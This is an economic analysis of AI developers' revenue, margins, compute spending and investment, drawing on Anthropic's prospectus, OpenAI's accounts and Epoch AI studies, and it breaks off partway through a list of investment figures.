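Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and that together they supplied 74 per cent of revenue. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each. Nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million.

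OpenAI started with consumers and has moved towards businesses. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that business customers' share of its revenue passed half in the third quarter. Blake's article appeared on a minor news site, but Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* had said in the summer that OpenAI was on course to reach that point by the end of the year. If the other half comes from consumers, it is about $25 billion a year, or an average of roughly $25 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, including those who pay nothing. Consumer sales are still growing, and Mills reported that they rose by more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

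Coding agents, which write and test software, probably account for more of the recent growth than any other product. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had a run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credit it with raising Anthropic's total run rate from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Programmers also use Claude through other companies' products, so sales of Claude Code understate how much Anthropic depends on programming.

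Some of those other companies may be very large customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025. Investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that resell access to models. Revenue became less concentrated in the first nine months of 2026, when no customer exceeded 10 per cent. The five largest together supplied about 25 per cent over that period and 21 per cent in the third quarter.

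When the maker of a coding tool pays Anthropic, that does not prove that anyone outside the AI industry is paying. The payments will last only if programmers and their employers pay the maker enough to cover them. Anthropic says that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts believe much of this came from distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. These buyers are competitors, and Anthropic wants to stop them.

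### Better models or wider adoption

You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because models improve or because more people adopt the models that exist. Adoption usually slows after a few years, once most of the people who want a product have it. If adoption is the main cause, revenue growth should slow from a tripling each year to a doubling, then to 50 per cent, and finally to the 20 or 30 per cent of today's large technology companies. If better models are the main cause, rapid growth can continue as long as the models keep improving. The two causes can also work together, with each new ability starting its own wave of adoption.

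ChatGPT started one such wave. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. Coding agents seem to have started another wave at the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. You and Bye think this wave may also settle down quickly, and that what happens afterwards depends on how many thresholds remain, such as AI that can complete large projects or do most office work.

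Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, which means that its customers from a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then. Its total revenue rose about thirteenfold over the year. If the retention figure covers all customers, around two-thirds of revenue now comes from this group. Such a large increase suggests that the models became useful for more of these customers' work, although a company that gives an unchanged tool to more of its staff also spends more.

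The autumn slowdown fits both readings. Mowshowitz suggests several reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter: users disliked some of its new models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's terms for keeping customer data made its Fable model harder to buy. Business use may also dip in summer. OpenAI's sales then stalled too, at least partly because early users of GPT-6.2 were disappointed. Customers evidently notice quickly which model is better. However, a customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI does not change the two companies' combined revenue, and that also grew more slowly. Some of the money may have gone to Google, whose new Neon model has been gaining users. But growth would also have slowed if the customers easiest to win for coding agents had already signed up.

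Predictions of a slowdown have been wrong before. According to an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic reportedly expected its revenue to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but its run rate had grown about ninefold by October. You and Bye argue that revenue would keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving today, because many potential users haven't adopted them yet. They estimate that if the two companies pass $300 billion in revenue by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

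You and Bye also give what they call a very naive extrapolation. Generative AI revenue is already around a thousandth of the size of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They use this to show that within about six years, either AI revenue growth must slow or AI must transform the economy. They do not present it as a forecast, because growth normally slows as companies become large and because revenue is not the same as contribution to world output. The timing is quite sensitive to the growth rate. At the autumn's pace of 2.3 times a year, revenue would take about eight years to reach that size, and at 50 per cent growth about 17.

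### When a price cut raises revenue

The price elasticity of demand determines how cheaper AI affects spending. Suppose the quantity customers buy is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price and e is the elasticity. Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to P^(1−e). A price cut therefore raises revenue only if e is greater than 1.

If the price per token falls tenfold and the elasticity is 1.3, the quantity rises by a factor of 10^1.3, or about 20. Customers pay a tenth as much for each token but buy 20 times as many, so revenue doubles. With an elasticity of 0.7, the same price cut would raise the quantity only fivefold, and revenue would halve.

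Clean measurements of this elasticity are scarce because AI prices rarely change while everything else stays the same. In Anthropic's third quarter, for example, lower prices for new model versions and discounts in contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, an average price cut of roughly 3 per cent. Measured at the old prices, usage rose by about 52 per cent. If the price cut had caused all of that increase, the elasticity would be about 12, which is implausible. Customers also had new models and new uses for them, so it is impossible to tell from the quarter's accounts how much of the increase came from lower prices.

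*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that, among 18 models, those that cost 1 per cent more to train had prices about 0.43 per cent higher. This elasticity concerns how developers set prices and does not measure how much more customers buy when prices fall.

Spending data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and expenses, point to a low elasticity. 赵 relays in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that AI usage among Ramp's customers was still growing fast in the autumn while their spending was flat at best. Falling prices were offsetting all of the growth in use, which implies an effective elasticity of 1 or less. Better models were presumably raising use as well, so the response to price alone may have been even weaker. But the average price fell largely because customers switched to cheaper open-weight models, so the models they used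 before may not have become cheaper. Ramp's customers may also not be typical of the largest buyers, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing by nearly half in a quarter.

Demand for a single seller's model is also more elastic than demand for AI as a whole, because a cheaper model draws customers from its rivals. After OpenAI cut prices aggressively, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed for a week in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. If every developer made the same cut, none would win customers from the others, and total revenue would rise only if people found more uses for AI.

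Customers may have good reasons to ignore small differences in token prices. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that Anthropic's expensive Opus 4.8 could cost less per completed task than competing models because its answers were right more often. In a hypothetical case, a cheap model costs $2 an attempt and succeeds half the time, a better one costs $6 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and checking each attempt takes $20 of someone's time. A finished job then costs an average of $44 with the cheap model and about $29 with the better one. Even if the cheap model were free, a finished job would cost $40, because most of the expense is human checking, which cheaper tokens do not reduce. If no checking were needed, the cheap model would cost less per finished job, at $4 compared with just under $7.

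### Limits on company spending

A company that wants to control its AI bill can set a monthly budget, use cheaper models for routine work, or let fewer employees use the expensive ones. By June 2026 companies were objecting to their bills, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that businesses could become Anthropic's weak point if they rebelled against the cost. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47 per cent in the following quarter, although any limits that companies set may have contributed to its slower growth. The signs are clearer at OpenAI, where people inside the company attribute its flat revenue to customers who have not increased their spending.

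Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company has responded by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of September, its customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than it sold in the third quarter.

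AI is still a small expense for most large companies. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter these payments were less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses. A tenfold increase would still leave them below 1 per cent. A bill of that size is unlikely to worry a chief executive, though it may look very large in one software department's budget. So whether companies limit their spending may depend on whose budget the money comes from.

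### Open-weight rivals and the money for new models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's internal numbers, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. Many companies can then sell access to the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A price that low benefits users and helps AI spread faster, but it leaves little to pay for training the next model. The two conditions therefore conflict to some extent, because companies that develop new models need customers to pay more than the cost of running them.

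Even when elasticity is above 1, competition that lowers prices without lowering costs can leave a developer with less money for new models. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 of that on running the model, which leaves $6 for training and other costs. A rival then forces it to halve its price to $5. With an elasticity of 1.3, it sells about 2.5 times as much and its revenue rises by 23 per cent, but it keeps only $1 per million tokens, so the money left over falls by 59 per cent. If the cost of running the model also halves, to $2, the money left over rises by 23 per cent instead, so cheaper computing can help fund new models.

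Competition has become much stronger. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates the change to May 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14 per million tokens. In early 2025 DeepSeek priced a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, at $0.55 when OpenAI's cost $15. The paper argues that OpenAI's high price must have reflected market power, because no company could charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. The argument is persuasive if DeepSeek covered its costs, but it may have sold at a loss to win customers.

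The same paper estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years, and that DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months. These are very unlikely to be shares of revenue, because You and Bye put the annualised revenue of each dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion. If they are shares of use, DeepSeek's models were widely used but earned the company very little.

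Open-weight models have also reached some of Anthropic's most important customers. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. American companies now host Kimi K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes two common objections to Chinese models. Amazon released an open model called Ergo in December, and can afford to give it away because it also earns money renting out the computers that run it.

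So far, however, most of the money has gone to the leading models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in May 2026 that these models received the vast majority of what developers paid for access to models. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, and customers buy both. Customers will apparently pay a lot for better work, but an AI company can charge the higher price only until a cheaper model does the same work well enough. To keep its income, the company must keep producing better models, and it needs that income to produce them.

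Developers can also try to earn more by selling finished products, such as tools for lawyers, but they then compete with their own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal.

### How fast firms can change

Firms need time to respond to lower prices. Programmers adopted AI quickly because they already work on computers, can test the results, and can often start using a new tool without asking many other people. An insurance company has to connect a model to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and redesign its jobs before the model can handle much of the work. Similarly, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more from a new layout with a motor on each machine.

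There are some signs of faster change. The consulting firm PwC says it used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, though PwC sells such projects and so has an interest in publicising the best results. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but having access does not show how much they use it or whether they work differently. Payments to Anthropic make up a small share of large companies' expenses, which suggests that adoption is widespread but use is still light.

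Because of this delay, a price cut brings in only part of the extra use at first, so the elasticity starts low and rises. Suppose it is 0.5 in the first year and 1.5 once firms have had several years to reorganise. If the price halves, revenue first falls by 29 per cent and eventually rises to 41 per cent above its original level. A developer needs enough money to survive the years in between. Google and Amazon can cover that period with income from their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors being willing to wait.

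## Whether revenue covers the cost of serving and training models

How long investors have to wait depends on which costs a developer's sales already cover. Arguments about whether AI is profitable often mix up three questions:

- Does revenue exceed the cost of inference? If not, more use of the same kind makes the loss bigger.
- Does a model earn back its development cost before a better one replaces it?
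- Does the whole company make money in a year when it is also paying for the next model?

### How profitable models can add up to a loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion in its first year building a model. In the second year the model brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves $2 billion, twice what it cost to develop. But the company also spends $4 billion that year on a successor, so it loses $2 billion overall. Each later model also costs four times as much to develop as the one before and earns twice that cost after running costs.

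| Year | Earned by the current model, after inference | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | –$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | –$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | nothing | +$32 billion |

Each model earns twice its development cost, but the company's losses grow until it stops developing models in the fourth year. Suppose each model earns r times its development cost in the following year, and development spending grows by a factor of g each year. If the company spent D on development last year, its profit this year is (r − g) × D. In this example, r is 2 and g is 4, so the company loses money. It would make a profit in any year when development spending grew by a factor of less than 2.

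According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei have both suggested that their companies work roughly like this. The argument requires r to be greater than 1. If models earn back less than they cost, the company can make a profit only by cutting its development spending every year, and it will then probably fall behind its rivals.

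### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a study by Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View. Only company-wide figures are known for OpenAI's finances, so the researchers counted all its sales while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They estimated sales of about $6 billion for the period, based on monthly revenue of just over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion in December.

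By one estimate, OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference, including for free users. That leaves a gross profit of $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 45 per cent. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60 to 80 per cent. Staff who ran the products cost about $1 billion more, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. After these costs OpenAI roughly broke even, before any spending on research and development. It also owed Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, or $1.2 billion, which probably left it with a loss.

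The 30 per cent figure dates from a revision in March 2026. The original January version had a higher gross margin because it used a lower estimate of inference costs and counted computing for free users as marketing. The revision moved that computing to inference, which lowers the gross margin but does not change the profit or loss after all running costs.

Sevilla and colleagues derived their estimate of the gross margin from a reported margin of 33 per cent for OpenAI's inference in 2025, so any error in that figure carries over to theirs. They assigned a share of the cost to GPT-5's period in proportion to revenue and added some spending on other equipment.

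More importantly, they found that GPT-5's gross profit did not cover its development cost. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months between the releases of its earlier model o3 and GPT-5. The $2 billion of gross profit covered only 40 per cent of that $5 billion. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the full amount, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Recovering it in four months would have required a gross margin above 80 per cent. Competition shortened the model's life, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

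Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their $5 billion figure is rough. It leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 built on, and includes work that also helped later models. Even so, OpenAI's gross profit would have covered the true cost only if that cost was less than half their figure. They still think AI companies could well become profitable, and mention Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023.

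### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, provides much better evidence than outside estimates. Anthropic divides its revenue by its spending on compute and infrastructure and calls the result "compute efficiency". The table combines figures from the filings as reported in Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article about the prospectus; Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026); and Sacra's profile of the company. Some compute figures are calculated from the published growth rates and totals.

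| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $0.68 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
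| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about two-thirds of its spending on compute. The ratio for the fourth quarter is slightly uncertain, because Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives it as both 67 cents and 0.69. Either figure implies that Anthropic spent about $3.0 billion on compute that quarter. The third-quarter ratio can be checked using MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which reports that compute spending grew by 382 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth implies spending of about $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and a ratio of 0.68.

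By the second quarter of 2026, revenue had risen more than fivefold while compute spending had not quite doubled. In the third quarter, however, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of additional compute, up from 32 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic says the main reason was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The ratio of revenue to compute spending would have stayed at 2.08 if this short-term compute had cost about a third less. Anthropic may also have used some of the additional compute to train models rather than to generate that quarter's sales.

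### Whether Anthropic makes money

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter of the seven. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

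Anthropic's own "adjusted" profit also leaves out the shares it gives to employees. Nolan reported that its margin on that basis was 19 per cent in the second quarter and 15 per cent in the third. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing quarters, but they overstate the company's profitability because its other shareholders bear the cost of those shares. With everything included, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a little under 4 per cent of sales.

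Anthropic's business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In the first half of 2025 it had used up $1.5 billion. Cash flow can be positive despite a loss because some costs, such as shares given to employees, use no cash. Anthropic also earned $1.1 billion in interest on money it had raised from investors. Because this was larger than the operating loss, Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calls the company a bank with a loss-making AI business on the side. He is right that the interest will disappear as Anthropic spends its cash, but even without it the business would have generated about $2.8 billion.

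The filings do not divide costs among individual models, but a rough version of the GPT-5 test is possible. In the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill by $13.1 billion. In the previous two quarters, it spent about $6.4 billion on all compute, including training. Researchers' pay would raise the development cost, and the share of sales that cloud companies keep would reduce the $13.1 billion. But the $13.1 billion already excludes what Anthropic spent on compute to train its next models. The models it was selling in mid-2026 therefore seem likely to have earned back their development cost, which GPT-5 apparently did not.

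Anthropic as a whole was close to breaking even while it developed new models. Whether that continues depends on sales keeping up with payments due under its compute contracts. Those payments total $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Nearly all of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $10 billion borrows $100 million on a note that converts into 1 per cent of its shares. If the company's value rises to $25 billion, those shares are worth $250 million. Until the lender converts, the company records the note as a debt, so its accounts now show a debt of $250 million and a loss of $150 million, even though it has not paid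 any money out.

The same thing happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, according to Sacra. The increase in the value of its notes and similar instruments added $72.4 billion to its loss. Revaluing agreements to sell such notes added another $8.8 billion, according to Parekh. These two items plus the operating loss, minus the interest it earned, equal the net loss, apart from rounding.

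When the lenders convert their notes, the debt will disappear and existing shareholders will own a smaller share of the company. This is a real cost to them, but it is unrelated to the cost of running Claude. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. Revaluations also made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, and about $34 billion of the $42 billion loss for 2025, which *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported from a draft of the prospectus.

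### OpenAI's loss in 2025

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, made the accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting.

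The $39.5 billion difference between the operating loss and the net loss came from outside OpenAI's ordinary business. Much of it was probably another revaluation of investors' rights to shares, like the one that reportedly made up half of the net loss in the first half of the year. The operating loss is the better measure of how much OpenAI's spending exceeded its income. That year's operating loss was nearly two-thirds of the deficit that Uber accumulated over 14 years.

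OpenAI spent most of the $34 billion on developing and running models. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent about $15 billion on research and development and $8.8 billion on inference. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, supplies it with computing and receives a share of its revenue.

If these estimates are right, OpenAI would have lost about $6 billion in 2025 even without spending on research and development. That is noticeably worse than the near break-even the same study found for GPT-5's period. Part of the difference is Microsoft's share of revenue, about $2.6 billion for the year, which the study left out of its margins because the payment divides income between two companies. OpenAI may also have spent more on research, or on other staff and marketing, than the study assumed.

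Anthropic lost about $7.7 billion that year on revenue of $4.6 billion, excluding the revaluation of its notes. That is $1.68 for every dollar of sales, compared with an operating loss of $1.60 at OpenAI. Anthropic has since come close to breaking even because its revenue grew much faster than its costs. OpenAI's revenue has grown more slowly, and its 2025 accounts cannot show whether its costs have since come under control.

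### Whether AI companies sell inference at a loss

Zitron and other sceptics argue that AI companies charge customers less than it costs to serve them, and that their reported margins hide this by leaving out free users, training or the true price of compute. If companies were losing money on inference alone, the condition of having paying customers at scale would be far from met.

OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025 and around $4 billion on inference for free users. Its margin after inference costs was 66 per cent of revenue if only paying users are counted, and about a third if free users are included. The sceptics are right that the higher figure is misleading as a measure of the whole business, because OpenAI has to pay for all of that computing. The lower figure is still positive, though, and free users may eventually bring in money. Sevilla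 and colleagues estimate that advertising in ChatGPT could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

Whether training costs are counted explains some of the most contradictory claims. The margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must exclude most of Anthropic's training costs, because compute of all kinds took 48 per cent of the company's revenue even in its best quarter. That margin applies to inference, not to the company as a whole.

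Anthropic's compute figures are harder to dispute because, as Sacra notes, they cover more than serving customers. Even if Anthropic had used all of this compute for inference, its revenue would have exceeded the cost by 52 per cent of sales in the second quarter of 2026 and by 42 per cent in the third. The cloud companies' share of sales would reduce these margins, perhaps by about ten percentage points. Since Anthropic also trains models, its true margin on inference must be higher than this calculation suggests. It was therefore not selling inference at a loss overall in 2026, at the prices it paid for compute.

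The ratio of 0.68 in late 2025 does not show that Anthropic was losing money on serving its models. In December 2025 the company projected a gross margin of around 40 per cent. If that was accurate for the year, inference cost it at most about $2.8 billion, out of a compute bill of roughly $7.4 billion, and most of the rest would have gone on training and research.

AI companies can still lose money on some products and customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $250 million on computing for videos made with its Sora 2 model, which probably earned very little. Companies can also lose money on the heaviest users of flat-rate subscriptions. Company accounts combine these losses with profitable sales, so we cannot tell from them how many customers would leave if each had to pay the full cost of what they used.

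The accounts are also of limited use in testing the claim that compute is subsidised, because they record what a developer paid for computing, not what the supplier spent to provide it. Hyperscalers that have invested in developers could charge them less to help those investments succeed. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute would have had to cost 72 per cent more before its whole compute bill exceeded its revenue. A subsidy that large seems unlikely, because about half of the bill was for short-term capacity that already cost more than Anthropic's long-term contracts.

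A much smaller subsidy could decide whether the company as a whole is profitable. An 18 per cent increase in compute prices would have eliminated Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter. OpenAI was more exposed in 2025. Most of the money it spent on providing its products went to Microsoft, and if its computing had cost about 50 per cent more, inference would have used up all of its revenue before it paid for any research.

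## How revenue and borrowed money become computing capacity

AI developers buy computing with money from customers and investors. They use this computing to train and serve better models, which bring in more revenue. Investors then pay for more computing because they see that revenue and hope it will grow.

### One year of the loop

Suppose a developer triples its yearly spending on compute from $10 billion to $30 billion, while hardware improves to provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar. Its capacity then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4, or 4.2. If the developer splits this capacity between training and inference as before, it can train its next model with 4.2 times as much compute and sell 4.2 times as many tokens.

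To triple its spending again without relying more on investors, the developer also has to triple its revenue. It can do this if customers buy all the additional tokens and the price per token falls only as fast as the cost of computing, because it would then sell 4.2 times as many tokens at a price 1.4 times lower. Lower prices alone would probably not attract that much use, since the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 4.3, so most of the new demand has to come from more capable models.

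Capacity grows more slowly if any of the links weakens:

| Change to the example | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2-fold |
| Suppliers raise their prices by 20% | 3.5-fold |
| Hardware delivers only 1.1 times as much per dollar | 3.3-fold |
| A quarter of the capacity arrives too late to use | 3.2-fold |
| Spending only doubles | 2.8-fold |
| Spending stays the same | 1.4-fold |

Weak demand takes longer to have an effect, because investors can cover the gap between revenue and spending for a while. Suppose the developer's revenue starts at $15 billion and doubles each year, while its compute spending starts at $10 billion and triples. In the second year, both reach $30 billion. In the third, it earns $60 billion and spends $90 billion on compute, so investors must supply $30 billion before it has paid any staff. If they refuse, spending can grow only as fast as revenue.

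In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.8 times as much on compute as a year earlier, and its revenue was about 12 times as high. Few other companies can grow that fast, and the industry as a whole can't do so for long. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. If that spending then tripled two years in a row, it would reach $6.8 trillion, more than all private fixed investment in the United States, which the paper puts at about $5.5 trillion. Beyond that point, spending could keep tripling only if AI had already made the economy much larger.

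### How models of AI takeoff treat investment

In GATE, Epoch AI's formal model of AI takeoff, investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute automates a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the additional output pays for more chips and research.

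In the basic version of GATE, a single decision-maker who knows the future divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Investment therefore responds to returns that are still years away. Adjustment costs make very rapid expansion expensive, but the model leaves out panics, bankruptcies and the need to convince lenders. Under these assumptions, it can be worth investing far more in AI than companies do now, long before customers pay for it.

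Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* instead sets spending on AI by a rule. Spending grows at a steady rate until AI can do a certain share of cognitive work. Investors then "wake up" and spending grows faster, until it reaches a ceiling set as a share of world output. AI also takes over a growing part of the research on chips and software, which speeds up progress in both. Davidson's median estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

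Investors in Davidson's model react to what AI can already do, which is more realistic than perfect foresight, but they don't consider profit. If AI passed the threshold and competition then pushed its price down to cost, spending in the model would still accelerate, whereas real lenders might stop lending. Both models describe how fast the loop could run if financing kept up, but neither includes a company that signs a ten-year contract and then runs out of cash, so they can't be used to test whether customers will pay enough.

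### What the equipment has to earn

How much customers must pay depends on how long the equipment lasts and what return its owners expect. If equipment costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r, the owners need the same amount each year:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, its owners need about $264 billion a year to recover that money and earn 10 per cent a year on the amount not yet repaid. Power, staff and all other costs are extra.

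| Useful life | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $367 billion | $402 billion | $438 billion |
| 5 years | $231 billion | $264 billion | $298 billion |
| 8 years | $155 billion | $187 billion | $223 billion |

The equipment's useful life matters more than the return. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years instead of five, its owners need another $138 billion a year, while raising the return from 10 to 15 per cent adds only about $34 billion.

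To apply this to the five companies, we need to estimate their AI spending. We count anything above the roughly $155 billion they spent in 2022, much of which went to warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. That gives $71 billion for 2024, $226 billion for 2025 and $600 billion for 2026, or roughly $900 billion in total. To recover that over five years with a 10 per cent annual return, the owners need about $237 billion a year. This figure is a little too high because buildings last longer than five years, but it also leaves out xAI and the smaller AI cloud companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025.

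A measure of AI revenue should count each dollar only once. When a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $58 of that to a cloud company, the AI industry has received $100 from outside, not $158. Counted this way, generative AI revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. It had probably passed $200 billion by November, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone added $25 billion after August.

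Customers do not yet pay enough to cover the cost of the equipment, even before counting power and staff. The shortfall is larger than it appears from the totals, because only part of the revenue reaches the equipment's owners. Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If that share were typical, owners would receive about $116 billion of the $200 billion, roughly half of what they need. However, much of the equipment bought in 2026 has barely come into use, and some of it improves advertising and search, which earn money that nobody records as AI revenue.

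Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend much more next year, $1.09 trillion in 2027, which would raise the required revenue to about $480 billion a year. If total AI revenue kept growing 2.3-fold a year, the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, it would reach roughly $600 billion by the end of 2027. That would cover the cost of the equipment only if most of the revenue went to the companies that own it.

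### The revenue gap of 2024

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made a well-known estimate of this kind in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. He doubled Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of $150 billion a year to include the cost of the rest of the data centre. He then doubled the result so that the companies using the computing could earn a 50 per cent gross margin, which brought the required revenue to $600 billion. Cahn generously credited the industry with $100 billion of revenue, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

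Revenue has since grown far faster than most people expected, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about twenty times what they did at the start of 2025. But investment has grown too. Under Cahn's method of doubling AI spending, the $600 billion of spending in 2026 requires $1.2 trillion of revenue. Revenue is about $200 billion, which leaves a gap of about $1 trillion, twice as large as Cahn's. It covers a sixth of the requirement, the same share as Cahn's $100 billion did, but his figure was a generous allowance, whereas the $200 billion is an estimate of what customers actually pay.

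Cahn's method compares one year's purchases with one year's revenue, which overstates the gap when spending is growing quickly. If companies spent the same amount every year, they would always own five years' worth of equipment, which would have to earn 1.32 times the yearly spending to return 10 per cent. Doubling yearly spending to estimate the revenue needed would then be reasonable, because the rest would cover power, staff and profit. In 2026, however, most of the equipment is new and there is little older equipment to pay for, so the revenue needed that year is nearer $237 billion plus running costs than Cahn's $1.2 trillion. It will move towards his figure if spending levels off.

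### What productivity boom would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35290) assume that the five companies are not wasting their shareholders' money. They then calculate how much more productive AI must have become to make the investment worthwhile.

They start with the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, and they spent just enough to replace it, they must have owned about $620 billion worth. The companies' actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. In the model, this pays for:

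- replacing worn-out old equipment in the first year, at $155 billion
- expanding the stock of equipment to its new level, at about $1,047 billion
- replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, at about $1,250 billion

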